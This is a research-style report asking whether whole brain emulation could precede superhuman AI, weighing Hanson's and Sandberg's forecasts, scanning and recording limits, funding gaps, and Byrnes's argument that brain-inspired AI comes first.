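# Whether whole brain emulation could arrive before superhuman AI

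## What whole brain emulation is, and what it would mean for it to come first

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of copying a brain into a computer closely enough that the copy works as the original does. No one has yet done this convincingly for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. Neuroscientists are interested in it because an emulated brain would be far easier to experiment on than a living one. Others hope it would let a person outlive the body, which is why people often call it "uploading". It is also a possible route to machine intelligence, an alternative to the kind of AI that engineers now design and train.

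### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A typical neuron collects input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along a longer fibre, the axon. When the combined input pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike. This is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs down the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

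A brain's state at any moment depends on more than its wiring. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists ion concentrations, the density of receptors at synapses and chemical tags attached to proteins among the other factors. Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use, a process called plasticity that learning and memory depend on. Chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond, which is called neuromodulation. Brains also contain glia, cells that are not neurons and whose role in computation is poorly understood. Nobody knows how much of this an emulation would have to include.

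### Copying a brain without first understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report usually known as the roadmap, is the field's founding document. It grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked. They presented the report as a first draft on a speculative subject. Its basic idea is to scan the structure of one particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

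Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that nobody needs to understand the brain as a whole to copy it. A team would need a database of the relevant low-level facts about the brain, such as the shapes of its neurons and the location, size and type of its synapses, along with the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. A computer could then apply the rules repeatedly, and the brain's behaviour should emerge even if nobody can explain it. They gave the example of synchronised rhythms of firing, which may help the brain to bind concepts together. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will produce them without a programmer adding them.

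They thought emulation would require some understanding of the brain. Researchers would have to know which data matter before deciding what to scan, and know enough about normal brain activity to tell a working copy from a broken one. They expected this to take a broad understanding of many low-level processes, but far less than a theory of thought.

The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering. A programmer can reproduce an old computer in software by copying its logic operations and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because that detail does not affect the logic. Turbulent fluid allows no such shortcut, since events at the smallest scale alter events at the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that if the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. An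 informal poll at the workshop put the likely level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell. Two participants thought that early emulations might need finer detail, down to the states and positions of protein complexes. A poll at a small meeting is weak evidence, and experiments have not settled the question since.

### Emulation and simulation

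*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap and kept its main distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

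Sandberg and Bostrom put this in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, and I its input. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from a closely matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Read strictly, this definition would probably exclude brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system the smallest initial difference grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that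 the copy does something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different inner workings could produce the same pages.

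Usage is looser than these definitions suggest, even within the team. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the project, classifies language models as successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), but in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

To decide when a model deserves the name at all, the team introduced the term "minimal brain emulation". The web edition of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives the requirements in plain words. The model must

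- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, simplified units with no spatial extent that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold;
- operate at the timescale on which neurons spike.

The web edition's definition of a "whole" brain requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, while the full report's definition requires 90 percent of the neurons.

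A model could meet every item on the list and still behave nothing like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that meeting the minimum only makes a model a candidate, and that its faithfulness depends separately on how well its predictions match measurements from the real brain. The list also omits plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model whose synapses never change could apparently qualify, although it couldn't form lasting memories. In his guide, Schons sets a much higher bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which must include neurons with internal compartments, non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulators, the full growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body.

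### Recording, mapping and running

Zanichelli and colleagues say that emulating a brain takes three capabilities: recording its activity, mapping its structure, and running a model built from both. Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They did not list recording from living animals as a separate step. They hoped that researchers might learn to deduce from the scan itself what each neuron does, but no one has yet solved that problem.

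Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They insert electrodes that pick up spikes from nearby neurons, or engineer neurons to produce a protein that glows when they are active and film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the rest of the network responds, which gives evidence of cause as well as correlation. Modellers use some of the recordings to set quantities that the wiring doesn't determine, such as the strength of a given synapse, and hold others back to test the finished model. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once with single-neuron resolution.

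Mapping works on dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then remove the brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have completed such maps for adult fruit flies but for no mammal.

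Scanning would destroy the brain because its parts are so small. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres or less across, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that resolving them takes imaging at a scale of about 5 nanometres. Methods that leave the brain intact are far too coarse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the best resolution of functional magnetic resonance imaging at about 100 micrometres, thousands of times too coarse. Two-photon microscopy, which uses laser light, reaches about one micrometre but sees only a millimetre deep, because tissue scatters light. Electron microscopes need very thin slices. Expansion microscopy uses ordinary light, but technicians must first fix the tissue and swell it in a gel. Some X-ray methods avoid slicing, but they also use fixed tissue, and so far only in tiny samples. The roadmap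 mentions a proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas to measure a living brain from within using microscopic devices, but this is still speculative.

So any recording must come before the mapping, and a team that later discovers it overlooked an important molecule cannot go back to the same brain to look for it. With any method now in prospect, uploading a human means giving up the biological brain, whether the person dies naturally before the scan or is killed by it.

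For the last capability, modellers write equations for each neuron and synapse, connect them according to the map and adjust the unknown quantities until the simulated activity resembles the recordings. They may then attach the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that it responds to sights and sounds and its output produces movement. If the movement looks wrong, researchers can work out what to measure next by finding whether the fault lies in the map, the recordings or the equations.

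### Three finish lines

People who discuss when emulation will arrive often mean different achievements. One is a generic human emulation, built from data pooled from many brains. It would show the ordinary range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. Sandberg and Bostrom included something close to this in their success criteria and called it a "species generic" emulation.

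An upload is an emulation of one particular person, meant to carry on that person's memories and character. It would have to reproduce the wiring left by that person's experiences, as well as how human neurons work in general. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an early test, which is to train a snail or an insect, scan it, and see whether the emulation still gives the trained response. They left philosophers the separate question of whether an upload would be the same person or only resemble them.

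To compete with AI, emulations have to be cheap and fast as well as accurate. The LessWrong memo estimates that running a first human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, on 10,000 to 40,000 of the specialised chips that AI companies use. The memo relies heavily on a language model for such estimates, and they depend on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Even if the cost estimate is a hundred times too high, an hour of emulated work would still cost hundreds of dollars.

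A date for one of these achievements is little help in predicting the others. Schons has suggested the late 2040s for a first human emulation, with an error of decades, and the memo interprets this as a generic brain with frozen synapses. On that reading, his date is not a forecast of when a particular person could be uploaded.

### What "first" means

This report compares whole brain emulation with de novo AI, such as today's language models, which engineers design and train without copying a brain. Superhuman AI means AI that does nearly all intellectual work better than the best humans. AI already beats people at some tasks, and Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models had surpassed humans at many cognitive tasks. The open question is whether emulation could arrive before AI meets the much broader standard. Many forecasts are instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI),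 a lower standard that usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

Whether emulation comes first can depend on which milestone counts. A generic emulation running at a hundredth of normal speed a year before superhuman AI would be a major scientific achievement, and it would literally have come first. But it would do little for anyone who wanted emulated people to be doing the world's research by then, or who wanted to be uploaded.

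Some writers have expected emulation to come first because a brain gives engineers a finished design to copy, whereas AI, as Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008, had no clear measure of how far it was from success. Others expect AI to arrive decades earlier, since the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, still placed human emulation a few decades away in May 2026, while the LessWrong memo says AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years. Some people would deliberately develop emulation first, hoping that copied human minds would prove easier to trust than AI built from scratch. Others think that AI will arrive first and then develop emulation itself, perhaps within several years.

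## The case that emulation could come first

The best-known case for emulation first comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. He argues that copying a brain takes scanners, computers and models of brain cells, and engineers can measure how fast each is improving. But nobody can say how many insights are still needed to design a mind from scratch, or when someone will have them. If AI is hard enough, the people copying a brain could finish first.

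### Porting the brain's software

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that AI is one of the hardest design problems people have ever attempted. Computers would keep improving anyway, so machines as powerful as a brain might exist well before anyone could write software as intelligent as a person. By then, neuroscientists might have good models of the brain's small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, which would be enough to copy a brain in the way Sandberg and Bostrom later proposed.

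Programmers do something similar when they port software. To get an old program onto a new computer, they can study it, guess how it works and write a replacement. They can also write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program on it without understanding how the program works. Hanson thought that a good enough model of each small unit of the brain should exist, because physics and biochemistry act locally and brain states survive small disturbances. He granted that such a model might be hard to find.

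He also expected investors to fund the development of emulation, because uploads would be valuable workers if they had no human-level AI to compete with. Even an upload with crude eyes and fingers could write novels or do mathematics. Language models are now used for both kinds of work, so an emulation company could no longer count on having that market to itself.

In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, which he calls ems, Hanson (2016) expected cheap ems "within perhaps a century". In a talk on the book, he said the timing depends on how much fine detail the models must include, since finer detail takes longer to work out and more computing to run. He thought even the worst case would take roughly a century.

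Hanson also expects artificial minds that inherit all the details of the human mind to have a strong competitive advantage over minds whose makers have to reinvent those details. He reasons that systems such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes build up many detailed adjustments to their surroundings, and that the more of these a system has, the less sense it makes to redesign it from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricate systems of this kind, and the world economy has adapted to its details.

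### Asking AI researchers how far they had come

The argument also needs an estimate of how long AI would take without emulation. Hanson got his by asking researchers to judge past progress instead of predicting future progress. In 2012 he began asking people with about twenty years' experience in a subfield of AI how far it had come in those twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He kept adding their answers to a blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, until 2017. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

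Hanson guessed that the research he knew best, on probability, had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the same conference roughly agreed. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. In the post he concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and in his talk he said two to four centuries.

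These figures also explain the book's claim that AI built without emulation would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. At 5 to 10 percent every twenty years, a century of progress covers 25 to 50 percent of the distance.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, set out his results in a table. The main answers, with details from Hanson's post, were:

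| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
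| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
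| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given |

This is thin evidence for a forecast of centuries. Hanson asked only about fifteen people, mostly ones he met at conferences and talks, and their answers range from almost no progress to better than human. Cardie and Kautz gave figures for language that differ by a factor of two. The claim that nobody had noticed any acceleration fits the early answers better than the late ones. Kelley, Kautz and Legault reported a recent speed-up, around the time deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, was spreading through the field.

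Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that when surveys asked researchers directly for a date, they put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, far sooner than the answers about past progress implied. One possible explanation she gave was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

The extrapolation also depends on defining human-level AI as the point where the median subfield reaches human level, as AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* explained. A few subfields might get there much sooner, and people might reasonably call the result AGI.

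### Hanson's bets, and his view of language models

In an earlier wager with Joshua Fox, Hanson bet on emulation coming first. He staked, at even odds, whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 would have grown to. The bet settles when artificial minds of at least human level first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if emulations control most of the artificial share, and Fox wins if other AI does. In unclear cases, they agreed to ask whether the winning minds are closer to a copy of the cell connections in one particular human brain or to general algorithms of the kind that AI journals publish. Today's language models are plainly closer to the algorithms.

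He has also bet against Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, that ems will come before de novo AGI. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance in 2024. Forecasters there gave him a 1 percent chance of winning another bet, that the GPT series of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

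Language models seem to have made Hanson less confident that emulation will come first, without changing his mind. In an essay for The Blaze, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. Those are close to even odds, whereas in his book, AI was less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes another of his posts, in which he expected AI to transform the economy within the next few centuries, perhaps as emulations and perhaps "in more alien forms". According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, in 2024 he still expected ems to arrive before other kinds of cheap AGI.

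### Sandberg's model of when emulation could arrive

Hanson's century is a round number. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a method in which a computer repeats a calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, so that the spread of answers reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. He generated 100,000 scenarios. Each one went through these steps:

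1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. Sandberg centred this on detailed models of the electrical activity of neurons, following the roadmap's workshop, and let it vary by about one level. The level determines C, the computing power needed to run one brain in real time.
2. Draw a budget B for the computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computing. Sandberg resampled historical data and fitted an S-shaped curve M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, which rises steeply and then levels off. The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
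4. Draw a year within the next thirty when serious work on brain-scale scanning begins.
5. Add the time that scanning takes, from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. If the draw is negative, drop the minus sign.
6. Add the time neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This runs from the same starting year, but with a standard deviation of thirty years.
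7. Take the latest of the three dates, since emulation needs all of them: T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Sandberg's median date for emulation was 2064, with half of the dates falling between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4 percent before 2040. These figures exclude the fifth of scenarios in which computing levels off too early for emulation ever to arrive, a condition AISafety.info omits when it gives the 2064 median. Including those scenarios lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 percent and moves the median to between 2064 and 2080.

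Some writers quote 2059 instead, which was the median in earlier versions of the paper. Sandberg had used a different set of historical data on computing, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. He reported those results too, along with a variant in which computing power grows exponentially and never levels off:

| Assumption about computing | Middle half of dates | Median | Scenarios that never succeed | Last technology to arrive |
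|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Pure exponential | 2101–2129 | 2115 | None for lack of computing | Generally hardware |

Replacing the S-curve for computing growth with a pure exponential moved the median date about half a century later, even though the exponential has no ceiling. The exponential follows the slower long-run trend, while the S-curve picks up a spurt in computing after 2000. Even among the S-curves, the 90 percent range for how much computing a dollar buys in 2100 spans more than 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg thought emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 10^27 million instructions per second, roughly enough to model the brain's proteins. Energy could be a further obstacle.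 In some scenarios, running one brain would take more than the world's entire electricity production, and the model did not include the cost of energy.

Sandberg's distribution for neuroscience weakens the argument that emulation could come first. He called neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, and thought progress on turning scans into models probably couldn't be forecast until researchers knew much more about the problem. He also assumed that a solution exists. So emulation needs unpredictable discoveries of its own, and in more than a third of his main scenarios they arrived last.

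The order in which the technologies arrive also affects how useful the first emulations would be. If hardware comes last, emulations of smaller animals would give people plenty of warning, and $1 million would pay for at most one human emulation. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could be sudden and computing might already be very cheap. In the most extreme scenarios, $1 million would run billions of emulations from the start.

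Sandberg said that readers should treat the results very cautiously because the inputs were largely his own guesses. Metaculus forecasters have reached a similar date, but this is weak support because they may simply have read his work. In a copy of the page from October 2025, 173 of them put the first full emulation of a human brain in 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Their question was listed beside Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016).

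Sandberg's model doesn't include a date for AI. Its median date for emulation is 2064, well before AI would arrive on Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries. But under the model, emulation is so unlikely before 2040 that it would have almost no chance of coming first if superhuman AI arrived in the 2030s.

### What AI progress since 2020 does to the argument

The weak premise is that AI could advance only through slow conceptual work. At the pace Cardie reported in 2013, computers would have reached human level in language in the 2090s, and at the pace Kautz reported in 2016, not until nearly 2200. But Schons observed that language models had surpassed people at many cognitive tasks by 2025, so progress in language has been far faster than Hanson's method predicted.

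The method had a flaw that was visible before then. An answer of 5 percent in twenty years implies that human-level AI is more than 370 years away if conditions stay the same. But the computing power that AI researchers used grew about a thousandfold over those twenty years, and 370 more years of such growth would multiply it by about 10^55. A protein-level emulation of a brain, at Sandberg's 10^27 million instructions per second, would need a tiny fraction of that computing power. It is hard to believe that designing a mind could take so much more computing than copying one in such detail.

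Hanson could answer that AI lacked knowledge and that extra computing would not have supplied it. That was reasonable in 2012 but is much harder to defend now, because much of the progress since 2020 has come from training broadly similar systems with more computing and data. AI therefore came to benefit from the same steady improvement in computers that was supposed to favour emulation. Cheaper chips can also help AI straight away, whereas emulation also needs a brain scanner and models of brain cells.

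His argument about inherited detail has held up better, though it no longer clearly favours emulation. A language model learns much of what people know and how they reason from human writing, without anyone scanning a brain. Some of the detail is lost, as the earlier example of the model trained on a diary showed. But the model may keep enough of the detail that the economy depends on for companies to use it in place of human workers, which is the advantage Hanson expected ems to have.

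AISafety.info raises an objection that would apply even if language models had never been invented. Researchers who learn to model parts of the brain will probably pick up ideas that help them design AI, and they could use those ideas before they can copy a brain exactly. The page compares this to early aviation, where understanding how birds fly could help someone build a simpler fixed-wing machine. Emulation research might therefore produce brain-like AI before an emulation. Hanson's scenario avoids this only if people can model small pieces of the brain accurately and still learn little about how the whole brain works, which he assumed but had no way of showing.

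### If AI stalls or governments halt it

None of this shows that emulation is impossible, and Hanson's argument could still work if AI stops improving. Suppose more computing and data no longer make language models better, and further progress takes ideas nobody has. AI would then be in roughly the position he described in 1994, while work on scanning and cell models continued. The stall would probably have to last decades. On Sandberg's main figures, even if AI stalled until 2053, emulation would have only a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, counting the scenarios in which it never succeeds.

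The cause of the stall would also matter. If AI slowed down because computers had stopped getting cheaper, emulation would slow down too, since hardware was the last technology to arrive in more than half of Sandberg's scenarios.

Governments might also halt advanced AI on purpose, as some people want them to. If they banned the training of more capable models but allowed neuroscience to continue, emulation could gain the time it needs. A limit on large collections of AI chips would hold back emulation too unless it made an exception, because a first human emulation would probably need thousands of the same chips.

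## Why most forecasters expect AI first

In October 2025, the combined forecast of 434 people on Metaculus was a 1 percent chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. A separate question on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI then also stood at 1 percent. Neuroscientists who have given a date for human emulation tend to expect it decades later than the usual dates for AGI.

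Most forecasters expect AI first partly because AI researchers can test ideas much faster than people who work on brain tissue, and because companies can sell AI long before it reaches human level. Even if both fields moved at the same speed, emulation research might produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulation.

### Experiments in software and in tissue

An AI team can test an idea by changing some code, training a small model and running it on a set of problems, often within days. The largest models take months to train, in data centres that take years to build, but researchers can run smaller experiments in the meantime.

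Emulation researchers have to begin with an animal. Since 2019, Harvard, Google Research and Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, have been trying to record the neurons of a larval zebrafish and then map the wiring of the same fish. Schons says they needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scan its brain. When he wrote, the project had cost more than $10 million, and people were still correcting the software's tracing of the neurons. He expected later fish to be much cheaper.

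Better AI won't necessarily close this gap. Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously. He says PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, already reduces proofreading (correcting traced neurons by hand) about 80-fold. But he doubts that such gains will multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in order and can each fail. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of much of the tissue work, and technicians need years of practice to do it well. If software accounts for half of a project's duration, making the software instantaneous only halves the total.

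METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

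Neural recording has improved more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of recordings, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. According to Schons, microscopes can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require about 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse brain and about 17 trillion for a human brain. At the pace since 2008, recordings would reach the mouse rate in about 2050 and the human rate in the mid-2070s.

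Neither trend shows how far away its goal is. An AI system could complete week-long programming tasks and still be far from superhuman at other work. Emulation may not need a recording of every neuron. For larger brains, Schons expects researchers to increasingly infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, though he calls this approach speculative. A human emulation in the 2040s would require either that this approach works or that recording improves much faster than it has so far.

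### Money and people

An AI company can sell each model while it works on the next. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The buyers of AI hardware spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent in a year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon and Alphabet had since raised their plans. The total includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and much of the rest is a bet on future customers. So AI does not yet pay for itself in full, but having paying customers already makes it much easier to raise money for the next step.

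By comparison, Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for a first accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's. At their planned rate, the four companies would spend that much in a little over an hour. Schons estimates that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which could easily be ten times too low. Even at ten times his estimate, the cost would be comparable to what those companies planned to spend in 2026.

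Emulation also has far fewer people working on it than AI does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even when overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. A single leading AI company employs more than 500 people. Zanichelli and colleagues note that emulation is such a small field that each person who joins or leaves can change its direction.

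Emulation research can also produce things that people want before anyone emulates a human. Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, said in an interview that treating more patients with brain implants would help to develop the tools for emulation (Muehlhauser 2014, *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*). An implant that replaces a damaged part of the brain needs to read and reproduce neural signals, as an emulation does. Koene also asked whether the first emulation of a fly would start a race to emulate a human, since he suspected that the main difference was scale.

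But these products don't lead to emulation as directly as language models lead to better language models. A company selling an implant for the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, doesn't need to model the rest of the brain. No one has yet made the fly emulation that might start Koene's race. A few wealthy backers could speed up emulation a great deal, but it currently has much less funding than AI and no comparable way of earning more.

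### Why brain-inspired AI could come sooner

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI first. Its builders could use whatever they understood about the brain and fill the gaps with ordinary engineering, whereas emulation requires getting every important part right.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, developed the argument in more detail. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. On his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, contain hundreds of specialised circuits for things such as hunger and social instincts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

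1. The first models of each part of the brain will leave out things that matter. To find out what is missing, researchers have to learn what each part does and how.
2. By the time they can emulate a whole brain, they will therefore understand the learning algorithms in the cortex.
3. Anyone who understands those algorithms can program them into a computer and let them learn from data. This would give brain-like AGI without a scan of anyone's brain.
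4. An emulation also needs the scan, the specialised circuits and a way to carry over what the brain has learned, so it will be ready later.

Byrnes thinks researchers will probably understand the cortex before the hypothalamus and brainstem, because it is more uniform. He also says almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms already work on the cortex and the other learning regions.

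Hanson would reject the claim that researchers must understand how the brain works before they can copy it. In *The Age of Em*, he reasoned that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be largely insulated from the rest of the cell. He pointed to artificial ears and eyes, which work because engineers can ignore most of what happens in the tissue they replace. If the same is true throughout the brain, researchers could copy it without knowing what any circuit is for. Hanson allowed up to a millennium for people to understand cells well enough for this, so his argument is better support for emulation being possible than for it coming first.

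In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) replied with cases in which a simple behaviour has a very complicated cause. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes milk flow. Neuroscientists knew they were trying to explain this behaviour, but after the first convincing experiments they took another twenty years to work out how the neurons synchronise. In their 2008 model, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which normally collect input. An engineer could simply program an AI system to produce a pulse every few minutes, but an emulation built from the cells upwards would need to reproduce the mechanism.

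Another case involves chemical processes that last for hours. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it. In neurons that seem to be responsible, the new taste sets off two chemical processes within half an hour, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Researchers who tested those neurons on the assumption that only the last few seconds mattered might be unable to make sense of their data. If they left the processes out of an emulation, it would behave wrongly and they would have little idea why.

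Byrnes suspects that such oddities are common, though these examples are hand-picked and an emulation without food aversions would still be extraordinary. If there are as many peculiar types of cell and synapse as circuits to understand, modelling the components saves little work compared with understanding the brain. He also expects the number of circuits to be manageable, at most the low thousands, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and they have to build the whole body. In an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argued that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that nobody will be able to explain in practice. AI engineers could leave those out or replace them.

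Koene has moved part of the way towards this view. He said on the *Brain Inspired* podcast that he might once have emphasised that people can copy a brain without understanding all of it. He now considered that "a bit naïve", because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data and chosen the right model, and they have to test both. He said that researchers need to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works to tell whether a model works like one, and only then can they ask whether it is a particular person's hippocampus.

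Byrnes quoted this interview to support his own argument, but Koene did not say that AI would come first, and he still thinks that researchers can copy a person without understanding everything about them. They would learn how human brains work in general and take the rest from the individual's data. Byrnes adds that this general knowledge would be enough to build AGI. Koene's hippocampus example doesn't establish this, because a team might know enough to recognise a faulty model of the hippocampus and still be unable to design a general learning system.

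Koene's earlier work also suggests a way to test a model with less understanding. In the 2014 interview, he treated Muehlhauser's question about the right level of detail as a problem of system identification. Researchers treat a small piece of the brain as a black box, record its input and output signals, and find a function that turns one into the other. He cited Ted Berger, who used this method to build artificial replacements for parts of the hippocampus. If recordings covered every small piece, a team could find the faulty part of an emulation by comparing each piece with its recording, without knowing what the piece is for. This would weaken Byrnes's first step. But it requires far more recording than anyone can do now, and some neurons would have to be recorded for many hours.

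Deep learning offers another way to copy a brain's behaviour without understanding the brain. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed recording a mouse with cameras and sensors everywhere, then training a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. The result would at first be a simulation, and the method wouldn't give emulation an advantage over AI. When another commenter suggested training a network on human brain recordings, Byrnes answered that if such networks can reach human level at all, engineers will probably get there by training on video, which is far more plentiful. He added that the recordings would miss any memory the person didn't recall while wearing the equipment.

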